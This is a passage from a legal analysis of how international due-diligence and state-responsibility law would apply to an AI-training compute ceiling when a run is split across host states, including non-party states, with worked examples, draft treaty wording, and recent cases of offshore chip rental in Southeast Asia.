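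The International Court of Justice developed this duty over several cases. In Corfu Channel (1949), about mines in Albanian waters, it held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. But Albania controlled the area and could keep investigators out, so the Court let Britain rely on indirect evidence. It concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying because it kept a close watch on the strait.

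Pulp Mills (2010) concerned a factory that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to stop activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. The state must both pass suitable laws and be vigilant in enforcing them. Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution, but the Court found that Uruguay had broken a separate treaty duty to inform Argentina before authorising the work.

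In ruling against Serbia in the Bosnian Genocide case (2007), the Court held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, which depend on its influence over the people involved. The Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and warned against treating its reasoning as a rule for every treaty, so the ruling applies to a compute limit only by analogy.

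The Court drew on all three cases in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Under the opinion, due diligence includes appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures that take account of scientific information and international standards. It also includes assessing risks and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) describes these as the substantive and procedural sides of the duty. The Court applied the duty to the global climate, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another.

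Under general law, an accuser would find it difficult to hold A to the standard of care that the Court called "stringent" for the climate. The Court relied partly on a risk that science had "indisputably established", and there is no comparable agreement about the danger of a model trained with 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The opinion is also advisory and concerns the environment. A compute agreement could set a strict standard itself, but if it specified no standard, a tribunal would have less reason to assume a strict one.

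Four matters come up repeatedly in these decisions, though not as a fixed checklist: what the state knew, what it could do, whether it took reasonable measures, and how serious the harm was.

### What A knew or should have known

A's government may not have heard of the job. The operator knew who its customer was and how many chips that customer had rented, but a private company's knowledge isn't automatically the government's. If B's data centre is a department of its science ministry, B can't make that argument. Under Corfu Channel, an accuser can't simply claim that A must have known about anything so large on its own soil.

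A would find it harder to deny constructive knowledge, meaning what a reasonably careful government would have found out. A's site would pass Scher and colleagues' approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP about 18 hours into the two-month job, so under their draft A should already have had a file showing a foreign customer and a planned share 80 times the threshold. A careful official would then ask whether other sites were training the same model. As with D, A would have a good defence if the developer had lied convincingly, but a poor one if nobody had asked.

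If D or the treaty body sent A the developer's plan, showing a total of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, A would have actual knowledge of that total and could no longer rely on the lower figure in its own records.

### What A is able to do

A can close the data centre, cut off its electricity or order the operator to end the contract. A might argue that acting alone would have been pointless because the run could have continued in B and C. The Court rejected that type of defence in the Bosnian Genocide case. It held that a state must use the means it has even if they would not have been enough.

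A can also compel the local operator to hand over billing records, and it can require anyone who rents chips in A to disclose the whole run. That requirement would cover the developer without A's officials having to enter its offices in D.

The two courts lean in different directions on whether poorer hosts owe less. The International Court allowed the required measures to vary with each state's capabilities, whereas under the seabed opinion rich and poor states have the same general duty. A poor host might reasonably lack engineers who can check training logs. But asking for the customer's name and the planned total compute before the job starts costs very little, so lack of money would be a weak excuse for not asking.

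### Whether exceeding the ceiling is itself a harm

A training run doesn't damage another country the way mines or a polluted river do. So if the host state's duty depended on proof of significant harm, the state could let the run finish and wait to see what the model did.

The best argument for treating the excess itself as harm is that each party gave up large training runs in return for the same promise from the others. A run above the ceiling deprives them of that bargain and may leave them facing a rival with a more capable model. But the developer is a private company that promised other governments nothing, so its run infringes their treaty rights only if some state has also broken its promise. An accuser trying to show that A is the state in breach can't assume that the run violated other states' rights, because that is what the accuser has to prove.

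The argument does work if another state is already in breach. Suppose D ordered the developer to exceed the ceiling and A knew. A would have knowingly allowed its territory to be used for D's wrongful act, which fits the rule in Corfu Channel fairly closely.

The treaty's text should settle what the host state owes for an ordinary private run. In Scher and colleagues' draft, parties promise to "not permit" prohibited runs. That wording is probably enough, since it doesn't mention damage, but it leaves open whether D's company is within A's jurisdiction. A clearer clause would read: "Each party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent the use of its territory for a training run above the ceiling, whoever directs the run and whether or not it causes damage."

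Even that clause might not cover a host that checked nothing, if no prohibited run took place. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, and the same reasoning would apply to a duty to prevent prohibited runs. Separate duties to pass a law and collect declarations would cover such a host, much as Uruguay's duty to inform Argentina applied whether or not the factory polluted the river.

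The treaty should also specify who may complain. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* explains that, under the climate opinion, states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole. A state that has suffered no injury can demand that another stop breaching such an obligation and guarantee not to repeat the breach, but it can't claim reparation for itself. If the compute ceiling had the same status among the parties, State E could demand that A close its site without proving that the model had hurt anyone. To claim compensation, a state would have to prove a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between A's carelessness and its own injury, which would be much harder.

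### The dispute over cyberspace

Governments have argued for years about whether a similar duty applies to computer networks. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential study by international lawyers working at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, holds that it does, though the manual isn't a treaty. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

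A group of government experts at the United Nations adopted a weaker, voluntary version in 2015. It says that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts carried out with information technology. A later expert group explained in 2021 that a state should take reasonable steps once it is aware of the activity, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks.

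France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said that a binding duty exists, and the African Union and the European Union took similar positions in 2024. The United Kingdom, Israel and the United States have denied that there is enough state practice to establish such a rule, and New Zealand has said it is not yet convinced. A United Nations working group open to all members ended in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent forum, but it left the 2015 norm voluntary. Supporters of a binding rule can now cite the climate opinion, because the Court derived the duty to protect the environment from Corfu Channel, though opponents can reply that the Court did not extend its reasoning to computer networks.

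The dispute matters for A because the two bodies of law differ on prevention. A government following the environmental cases must assess risks before it authorises an activity. Most of the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. A government following their view could wait until it knew, or should have known, of a particular operation, which might be too late for a two-month training run.

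The cyber rules also fit the example badly. They mainly address hostile activity, such as an attack on another country's computers, but D's developer is using rented chips with the owner's permission. The United States, which would be an essential party to any compute agreement, rejects a binding general duty for cyberspace. Negotiators would therefore be unwise to leave the host's duty to unwritten law.

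### Measures a host could reasonably take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips. The table applies several of them to State A, together with a job declaration and a legal power to halt training.

| Measure | What A would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | The developer's identity, owners and stated purpose | A customer can split a job among several providers |
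| Job declaration | Planned parameters, tokens and sites, and so the total of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | The developer may lie |
| Billing records | Evidence of about 390 chips running for two months | Each provider has records only of its own chips |
| Workload classification | A good indication of whether the chips are training a model | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
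| Electricity metering | Evidence of a large, steady load | Other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can look similar |
| Power to halt | An end to training at A's site | Training can continue in B and C |

Cloud companies already collect billing records, so A could hardly call it unreasonable to ask for them. Methods for classifying workloads are also fairly advanced. Ansari reports that software has used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across providers, as in the example. Meters built into the chips would be more useful, but developing them could take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips had them. Their absence therefore couldn't count as negligence under a treaty today.

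Ansari also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider would not need to see the customer's data or code. At the H100 speed used earlier, one chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the ceiling is

10^24 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

A warning at half that number would come after about 38 days at A's site. By then the whole run would have reached 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the ceiling. To be useful, the warning would have to come before A's site reached 40% of the ceiling. A site with a smaller share of the run would need an even earlier warning.

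A job declaration avoids this problem because it gives the total before training starts. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories. According to the article, a real agreement would also need cooperation from other states that host chips.

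It also explains why a host might hesitate. Detailed records could expose a company's trade secrets or reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power for military use. A's duty to take reasonable measures probably wouldn't require it to give foreign inspectors every record. For the count, A could send the treaty body the developer's declared total, the list of sites and its own chip-hours, and keep the code and training data confidential. Inspectors would need more only if those figures didn't match.

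A would also need its power to halt training in place before a dispute began. The three sites together perform about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so if A spent a month in court establishing its authority, the run would grow by about 10^24 FLOP. It would be more reasonable for A to suspend training temporarily and hold a hearing afterwards.

### Chinese training in Malaysia and Indonesia

Like the developer in the example, Chinese companies have rented chips in Southeast Asia to get around American limits on exports to China. No compute limit binds Malaysia or Indonesia, so neither country has broken a duty of this kind, and the press reports don't give training totals. But their experience indicates how much a host government might know.

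The best-documented early case dates from March 2025, when Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they planned to build models in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Asia Times reports that they rented about 300 Nvidia servers and apparently broke no law. Malaysia's government said in June 2025 that it was verifying the reports, so by then it was on notice of the practice, if not the details.

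A month later Malaysia began to require export permits for powerful American chips, to stop buyers from sending them on to other countries, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The requirement did not address remote use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, later gained access to newer Nvidia chips that stay in Malaysia, so the government would not learn from export permits what the company does with them.

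The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports a steady increase in offshore training after the United States restricted sales of another Nvidia chip that April. A data-centre operator in Singapore told the newspaper that the practice was "all legally compliant".

In Indonesia, a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech rented chips from the telecommunications company Indosat. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that Indosat bought 32 server racks with 2,304 chips, for about $100 million, after securing INF Tech as a customer. The servers were in Jakarta by October 2025. Even if they ran only as fast as the slower H100, the chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than two weeks. INF Tech obtained the computing power for its work on finance and health applications, but the report does not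 show that it trained a large model there. Indosat's chief executive said that all foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulation.

A case that became public in November 2026 shows how many companies can stand between a host government and the user. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. A Malaysian company, YTL, owned the building, and Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed. An official who asked only YTL might never have learned of Alibaba's involvement. An Alibaba subsidiary had also provided financing to Speedmatrix, according to filings described in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. Megaspeed denies illegally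 diverting chips to China.

iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access to foreign data centres would provide about 24% of China's total computing capacity by the end of 2026. Three quarters of those centres were in Southeast Asia. The institute warned that providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much capacity each uses, which makes the scale of remote access hard to measure.

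### The customer checks now being introduced

American governments have tried more than once to make cloud companies identify foreign customers. Ansari notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included customer identity checks by American providers, but the government revoked the order in January 2025. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 takes a different approach, extending American export controls to the remote use of chips.

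Under the new rule, exporters need to know whose work a foreign data centre does. They should keep records of the centre's checks on its customers, including whether people connected with China or another listed country own or control them, directly or indirectly, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before proceeding.

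The rule applies when a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in listed countries or have parent companies there. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If D were a listed country, A's 390 chips would be below the threshold, but the 970 chips at all three sites would be above it.

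A compute treaty could copy the provision on linked sites, but it would need a different threshold. The current one is based on the computing power available at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A customer with 700 H100s would stay below it all year while performing almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly nine times the per-run ceiling. The checks also focus on customers from particular countries, whereas a compute limit would apply to everyone.

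The American rule may not remain in its present form. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve the affected customers have until mid-February to obtain a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't itself subject to export rules. The department had also supported a bill to expand its legal authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had still not passed it in November.

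Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that his ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Operators had never had to disclose those details, and an analyst quoted in the article said most had promised their clients confidentiality. Companies that provide only buildings and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

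Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import, and it has begun to gather customer information. The disclosure rules will cover only chips subject to American export controls. The government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027.

If a compute treaty had already bound Malaysia, the government would have struggled to defend its lack of customer details 17 months after it began checking the first reports. The planned disclosures would help, because the number of chips sets an upper limit on the FLOP each site can perform. But they would not cover training on other chips, such as Chinese ones, or show how much of the same run was taking place abroad.

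The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026) reports that Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the country's use of AI chips broke no international law. She was right about compute limits. *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reports that ten days later she encouraged data-centre operators to find out who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. She also promised stronger enforcement, but encouraging operators to check is weaker than requiring it by law. An Indonesian researcher quoted in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* recommended that the government also use import data to find out how many AI chips enter the country and which data centres operate them.

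A warning from another government can also put a host on notice. The FBI asked Indonesian police to investigate suspected chip smuggling involving Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). A senior Indonesian official said officers had searched the company's local premises and found server racks without AI chips, but the police said they had not conducted any searches. If State A received a similar request about a training run, it could no longer claim ignorance, and it would need a clear record of what its officials did next.

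## When several states contribute and none exceeds the limit alone

If the treaty body accused States A and B of breaking the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, both governments would probably point to their own figures. Their defence would run like this:

1. A party breaches the ceiling only if it conducts a run above 10^24 FLOP or permits one within its jurisdiction.
2. The chips in A performed 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and those in B performed 0.7 × 10^24.
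3. A party conducts or permits only the part of a run that takes place on its territory.
4. So neither A nor B breached the ceiling.

The hosts might well leave out the third step, because it is the weakest, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Whether the ceiling covers the share or the run

An accuser has no reason to dispute the hosts' arithmetic. The opening premise is roughly right about the ceiling, but the treaty also imposes other duties. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, A could breach its duty to report in advance by reporting 0.8 × 10^24 as the run's total, or by reporting nothing, even if its defence on the ceiling succeeded.

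The opening premise also changes the draft's wording slightly. The draft requires the entity that conducts the run to be within the party's jurisdiction, but not the run itself. So if the developer comes within A's jurisdiction by using machines there, A has permitted it to conduct a run of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The host states have a stronger argument if only the local data-centre company counts as the entity within their jurisdiction, because that company may not have conducted a run at all.

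The hosts' claim that only the local part matters has little support in the text. The ceiling applies to a "training run", which the draft defines without any territorial limit, so it covers all three sites. The hosts' reading would also defeat the treaty's purpose, because ten states could each host 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP of one run without any of them being in breach, even though the model was trained with nine times the permitted computation.

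The hosts could find some support in Article V, which forbids parties to break up large groups of chips to avoid monitoring. The drafters evidently knew how to write a rule against splitting, but didn't write one for training. They had less need of one there, though, because a run is still a single run when a developer divides it. The defence is weaker still under Miotti's draft, which applies the ceiling to the finished AI system, so A and B can't count as having only 40% or 35% of a system when each has a full copy.

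The limit therefore most likely applies to the whole run, so the host states can't rebut the accusation by showing that each stayed below it. They can still argue that they didn't know about the rest of the run.

### What changes when a host learns the total

If the developer deceived a careful host, the host's defence lasts only until it learns the truth.

Suppose A and B both receive the developer's real plan on day 20 of the 60-day run. The three sites have performed about 0.67 × 10^24 FLOP by then, so the run is still below the ceiling. The table shows the run's final total, in units of 10^24 FLOP, if the sites that continue complete their planned shares and take on no extra work.

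| Who stops on day 20 | A | B | C | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| A only | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| B only | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.53 |
| A and B | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two hosts can just keep the run within the ceiling if they act together, but neither can do so alone. If A continues after day 20, it knowingly permits a run that will be twice the legal size, and its own meter reading no longer matters. If A stops and B doesn't, the run still exceeds the ceiling, but A has met its treaty obligation. If A learns the total only after the run has finished, it can no longer halt the run. It would still have to report it, but learning the total late wouldn't make its earlier hosting a breach.

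Another party could give A this knowledge through the draft's dispute procedure. Under Article XI, a party with a concern notifies the state it suspects, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The three sites would perform another 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in five days, so A would do better to suspend its part while it investigated.

### Helping another state to break the treaty

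A might also be responsible for helping another state's breach. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that aids or assists another state in committing a wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances of the act and if the act would also have been wrongful for the assisting state to commit. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated this rule as customary law.

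The Commission's commentary adds that the state must give its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. The help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential. One of the Commission's examples is knowingly providing an essential facility, and a data centre seems to fit that description.

But Article 16 covers help given to a state, and the developer is a private company. In the example, A can be responsible under this rule only if D is itself in breach.

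| What D did | What A did | Is A responsible under Article 16? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised carefully, but the developer deceived it | Knew the true total and let the work continue | No, because D committed no wrongful act |
| Ordered the run | Allowed the work without knowing the total | No, because A lacked knowledge |
| Ordered the run | Knew the total and supplied a permit or state-owned chips to help | Probably yes |
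| Never checked the developer's figures | Knew the true total and let the work continue | Probably not, because hosting the chips didn't help D neglect its supervision |

If A knew the total and did nothing, it may still have breached its own duty to halt the run. Article 16 adds little here, because the court held in Bosnian Genocide that complicity requires a positive act of assistance, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent by doing nothing. A's data centre belongs to a private company, so an accuser would have to identify something A's government did to help. B is more exposed to a claim of complicity if its data centre is part of a ministry.

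Host state A can't easily be held responsible for assisting a breach by host state B either. An accuser would first have to show that B was in breach, and B can argue, as A can, that it did not exceed the limit alone.

### Several states responsible for one act

Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them to account. It can't recover more in total than it lost, and a state that pays keeps any right it has to claim a contribution from the others. If A and B were both responsible for a single act, A couldn't get a case dismissed by arguing that the injured state should have sued B as well.

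Article 47 applies only to states that are already responsible, so it can't turn two lawful contributions into a wrongful one. It probably doesn't cover A and B even if both were careless. The Commission distinguishes one shared act from separate acts that cause the same damage, such as several states each polluting a river. When the acts are separate, each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. A's and B's failures to check the same customer look more like separate acts.

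The International Court of Justice's *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992) shows how an accuser can sue one of several states. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had jointly administered Nauru under a United Nations trusteeship, though in practice Australia ran the island. After independence, Nauru sued Australia alone over land ruined by phosphate mining. Australia objected that the other two governments were not parties to the case.

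The court rejected the objection. Australia had obligations of its own under the trusteeship, and the court could rule on them without first deciding whether Britain and New Zealand had broken theirs. It left open whether Australia would owe the full compensation or only a part. In a separate opinion in *Phosphate Lands in Nauru*, Judge Shahabuddeen (1992) went further and called the three governments' obligations joint and several. The court never decided how much Australia owed, because Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million, and Britain and New Zealand each contributed A$12 million.

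A party could therefore bring a case against A alone for permitting the run. A claim that A had assisted D would face a serious obstacle in the ICJ if D hadn't accepted the court's jurisdiction. The court would have to find D in breach before it could rule on A's assistance, and in the Monetary Gold case of 1954 it refused to rule on an absent state's responsibility.

Neither draft treaty guarantees that a court would hear the matter. Miotti leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose. Scher and colleagues give them to an Executive Council, which makes such decisions by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China. If D were one of those two countries, it could block a finding against itself, and any claim that A assisted D depends on that finding.

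### What the Channel Tunnel case decided

The companies that operate the Channel Tunnel claimed about £30 million from Britain and France after migrants from a hostel at Sangatte, near the French terminal, repeatedly broke into the site to reach Britain. The companies counted 50,345 interceptions in 2001 alone. They argued that the two governments were jointly and severally liable, meaning that a claimant could recover the whole amount from either one and leave them to divide the cost.

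The tribunal rejected this argument in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2007). It held that being partners in the project did not by itself make either government responsible for the other's acts. Responsibility depended on which obligation had been broken and on the circumstances. But the tribunal found that both governments had breached their contract with the companies by failing to maintain normal security around the terminal. It postponed deciding how to divide the damages.

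One arbitrator, Lord Millett, read the contract differently on Britain's position. In *Dissenting Opinion of Lord Millett*, he accepted that the main obligation was joint and several, but thought that Britain had no liability over Sangatte, apart from a point about the costs of removing migrants. *Invoking, establishing and remedying state responsibility in mixed multi-party disputes*, a chapter on the case, starts from the position that international law has no general rule of joint and several responsibility, although a treaty can create one.

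The tribunal was clearer about joint bodies. Britain and France had set up a commission to supervise the tunnel on behalf of both states, and the tribunal said that both would be responsible if an action by the commission broke the contract. A and B have no such body in the example. The European training network described earlier might well have one, and if it ordered a run above the ceiling, each government behind it would be responsible for the same act. None of them could then defend itself by arguing that the FLOP used in its own country was below the ceiling.

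### Making each state liable for the whole

The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (1972) makes states that launch an object together jointly and severally liable, so each is liable for all the damage the object causes (Article V). A state that pays can claim a contribution from the others, and the participants can agree in advance how to share the cost. Launching from a state's territory or facility is enough to make that state a participant.

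Applied to compute, that last rule would treat A as a participant in the whole run, whatever its share. But the convention deals with compensation for death, injury and damage to property, and victims of damage on the ground don't have to prove that anyone broke a rule. A compute ceiling is meant to stop a run before it causes damage, and a rule about who pays compensation afterwards wouldn't determine which state had to stop it.

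In *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020) argue that the existing rules of general international law hardly cover several states that together cause a single, indivisible injury. Under their principles, which aim to fill this gap, states share responsibility when they commit one or more wrongful acts that contribute to such an injury. The principles are a proposal by scholars and don't bind governments.

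The 2019 *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* would be of limited help in the example. They require the states to have committed a wrongful act, so they can't turn two lawful shares into a breach. They also exclude "legal injury" from their definition of injury, so violating another state's rights is not enough. If the developer stored the finished model and never used it, the run would have broken the limit but might have caused no injury as the principles define it. The principles would be much more useful if the model were later used in an attack that harmed another country.

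### When each share seems too small to matter

In the example, any two of the three hosts' shares together exceed 10^24 FLOP, so the run would have exceeded the limit even if one host had not taken part. If a state were responsible only when the run would have stayed within the limit without its contribution, none of the three would be responsible.

In Bosnian Genocide, the ICJ rejected a similar excuse partly because several states, each complying with its duty, might together have achieved what one state could not achieve alone. A and B are in that position on day 20, because neither acting alone would keep the run at the ceiling, but both acting together would.

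In its 2025 climate opinion, the court recognised that acts by various states and private actors can together cause significant harm, even when any one state's share is hard to identify. It also held that the ordinary rules of responsibility can deal with cases involving many responsible states and many injured ones, and that an injured state may proceed separately against each state that acted wrongfully. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025), in *ICJ*, report the court's conclusion that people harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations.

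The comparison with emissions works well for the excuse that others also contributed, which doesn't release a state from a duty of care in either case. Training is easier to deal with in one respect, because complete records would show exactly how much of the run each state hosted.

It works less well for deciding whether a breach occurred. Each additional tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the harm whatever the total is, but additional FLOP don't affect a run's legality until the total passes 10^24. If the other sites had contributed a total of only 0.1 × 10^24, A's 0.8 × 10^24 would have been part of a lawful run. A's legal position therefore depends on what happens in other countries, and A may not know that they are involved, whereas all governments know that other countries emit greenhouse gases.

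In its climate opinion, the court looked at whether each state had taken proper care. It did not hold that a state breaks the law merely because the world's total emissions are too high. The opinion therefore supports a duty on A to ask about the whole run and to stop its part if it learns that the run exceeds the limit. It gives much less support to a rule that A is automatically in breach once the three sites together exceed the limit.

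### Wording that would close the gap

Scher and colleagues already have part of the wording in their article on research. It forbids parties to assist prohibited research, and lists "hosting" and providing chips among the forbidden kinds of help. Their article on training has no matching clause. Copying it across would deal with a host that knowingly helps, without an accuser having to prove that D was in breach. A fuller version could read:

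1. The ceiling applies to the total computation of a training run, wherever the chips are.
2. No party shall allow chips on its territory to perform any part of a run whose planned or actual total exceeds the ceiling, however small that part is.
3. Before a run of more than 10^22 FLOP in total begins work on its territory, a party shall obtain the planned total and a list of all the sites, and send both to the treaty body.
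4. A party that learns that the total will exceed the ceiling shall halt the part on its territory within 24 hours, whether or not other parties halt theirs.
5. A party breaches paragraph 2 only if it knew, or with reasonable care would have known, that the total would exceed the ceiling.

The first two paragraphs prevent a state from arguing in its defence that its own share did not exceed the limit, and the fourth prevents each host from waiting for the others. None of them makes A responsible for B's failure to act.

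Host governments would object that this makes them liable for facts they cannot check. A's inspectors can count chips in A, but they have no right to enter the data centre in B, and the list of sites comes from a company in D. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty body might hold a report from B that would show that the list is false, but the draft guarantees that information only to the United States and China. It would be unfair to blame A for missing a fact that the treaty body knew and hadn't passed on, so the body should also have to tell each host what the others have reported about the same run.

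The fifth paragraph answers much of the objection, but it also means that a run of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP can finish without any party being in breach if the developer deceives every government skilfully enough. Deleting that paragraph would close this last gap and make hosts liable without fault, as launching states are for damage on the ground. But a government can see a rocket on its own launch pad, whereas A's compliance would depend on a foreign company's figures for sites A can't inspect. A's safest course might be to turn away any customer that also trains abroad.

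## Runs placed partly in states outside the agreement

State C hosts a quarter of the example run, 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This breaches no obligation, because State C never accepted the limit. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without that state's consent. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a chapter in a scholarly commentary on the convention, bases the rule on the sovereignty and independence of states and adds that it isn't absolute.

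C could take on some of the treaty's duties without joining. Under Article 35, a treaty can place an obligation on an outside state if the parties intend this and that state accepts in writing. Rights are easier to grant, because under Article 36 an outside state is presumed to accept a right unless it indicates otherwise. A treaty rule can also come to bind outside states as customary law, but this requires widespread practice that states regard as legally required, which a new compute ceiling would lack.

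The United Nations Security Council could bind C more quickly, because every UN member has already agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions it imposed on North Korea in 2006, after that country had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. But the support of the United States and China wouldn't be enough to pass a resolution against C, since Britain, France and Russia could also veto it.

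C isn't responsible for assisting D either, even if D's government ordered the run, because the rule on assistance only covers states bound by the same obligation.

### Whether C's share counts towards the total

None of this requires the parties to leave C's 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP out of the total. A rule that includes it places no duty on C. It only determines what A, B and D have promised not to permit. The parties could choose among three rules:

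- Ignore C's share and compare only the computation in party states with the ceiling.
- Count C's share whenever a party, or a company from a party, takes part in the run.
- Forbid parties and their companies to take part in any run that has a share in a non-party state.

In the original example, the choice doesn't affect the result, because the compute used in A and B alone exceeds the ceiling. Suppose instead that the developer trains the same model on 7 trillion tokens, using 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP in party states and 0.5 × 10^24 in C, for a total of 1.4 × 10^24. The table gives the result for this run and several others, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

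| Run | Ignore C's share | Count C's share | Forbid mixed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.8, B 0.7, C 0.5; developer in D | 1.5, unlawful | 2.0, unlawful | Unlawful |
| A 0.5, B 0.4, C 0.5; developer in D | 0.9, lawful | 1.4, unlawful | Unlawful |
| A 0.3, B 0.2, C 0.1; developer in D | 0.5, lawful | 0.6, lawful | Unlawful |
| C 2.0; developer in D | 0, lawful | 2.0, unlawful | Unlawful |
| C 2.0; developer in C | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

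Ignoring C's share is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors can visit every chip that counts. But the ceiling would no longer limit a run's total compute. A developer could use 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP in A and B and 5 × 10^24 in C while every party remained in compliance. Chips in C would also become more valuable than chips anywhere else, which would give C a good reason to stay outside the agreement.

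Counting C's share fits both drafts best, since neither limits the count by territory. That share is hard to prove, however, because no party can inspect the site in C. In the example, D can demand the developer's own figures. A and B would have to rely on whatever the customer told them and on the training software's records of the other sites if the developer were from C.

Even when the parties know the total, the counting rule can't stop the run by itself. If A and B refused to host the run of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the 240 or so H100s in C could do all of it in about five and a half months, instead of the two months it would take if A and B shared the work. The rule would only delay the run unless D also used its authority over its own company's work in C.

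A ban on mixed runs needs less evidence, because an accuser would have to prove only that a site in C took part, not how much it computed. But it would also forbid harmless work, such as a run of 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP to which a university in C contributes a sixth, and it would put A at risk whenever a developer concealed a small site in C.

The best arrangement is probably to count C's share and add a narrower ban. Parties could not join mixed runs above 10^22 FLOP in total unless C let the treaty body verify its part. The university could still join, and C's government would have to accept inspection or lose foreign partners.

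None of the three rules covers a model that is already trained when it arrives from C. Suppose a company in C pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a company in A then post-trains it with 0.09 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the work in A is a separate run below the post-training ceiling, but Miotti's ban on possession and use would cover the model itself.

### How older treaties put pressure on outsiders

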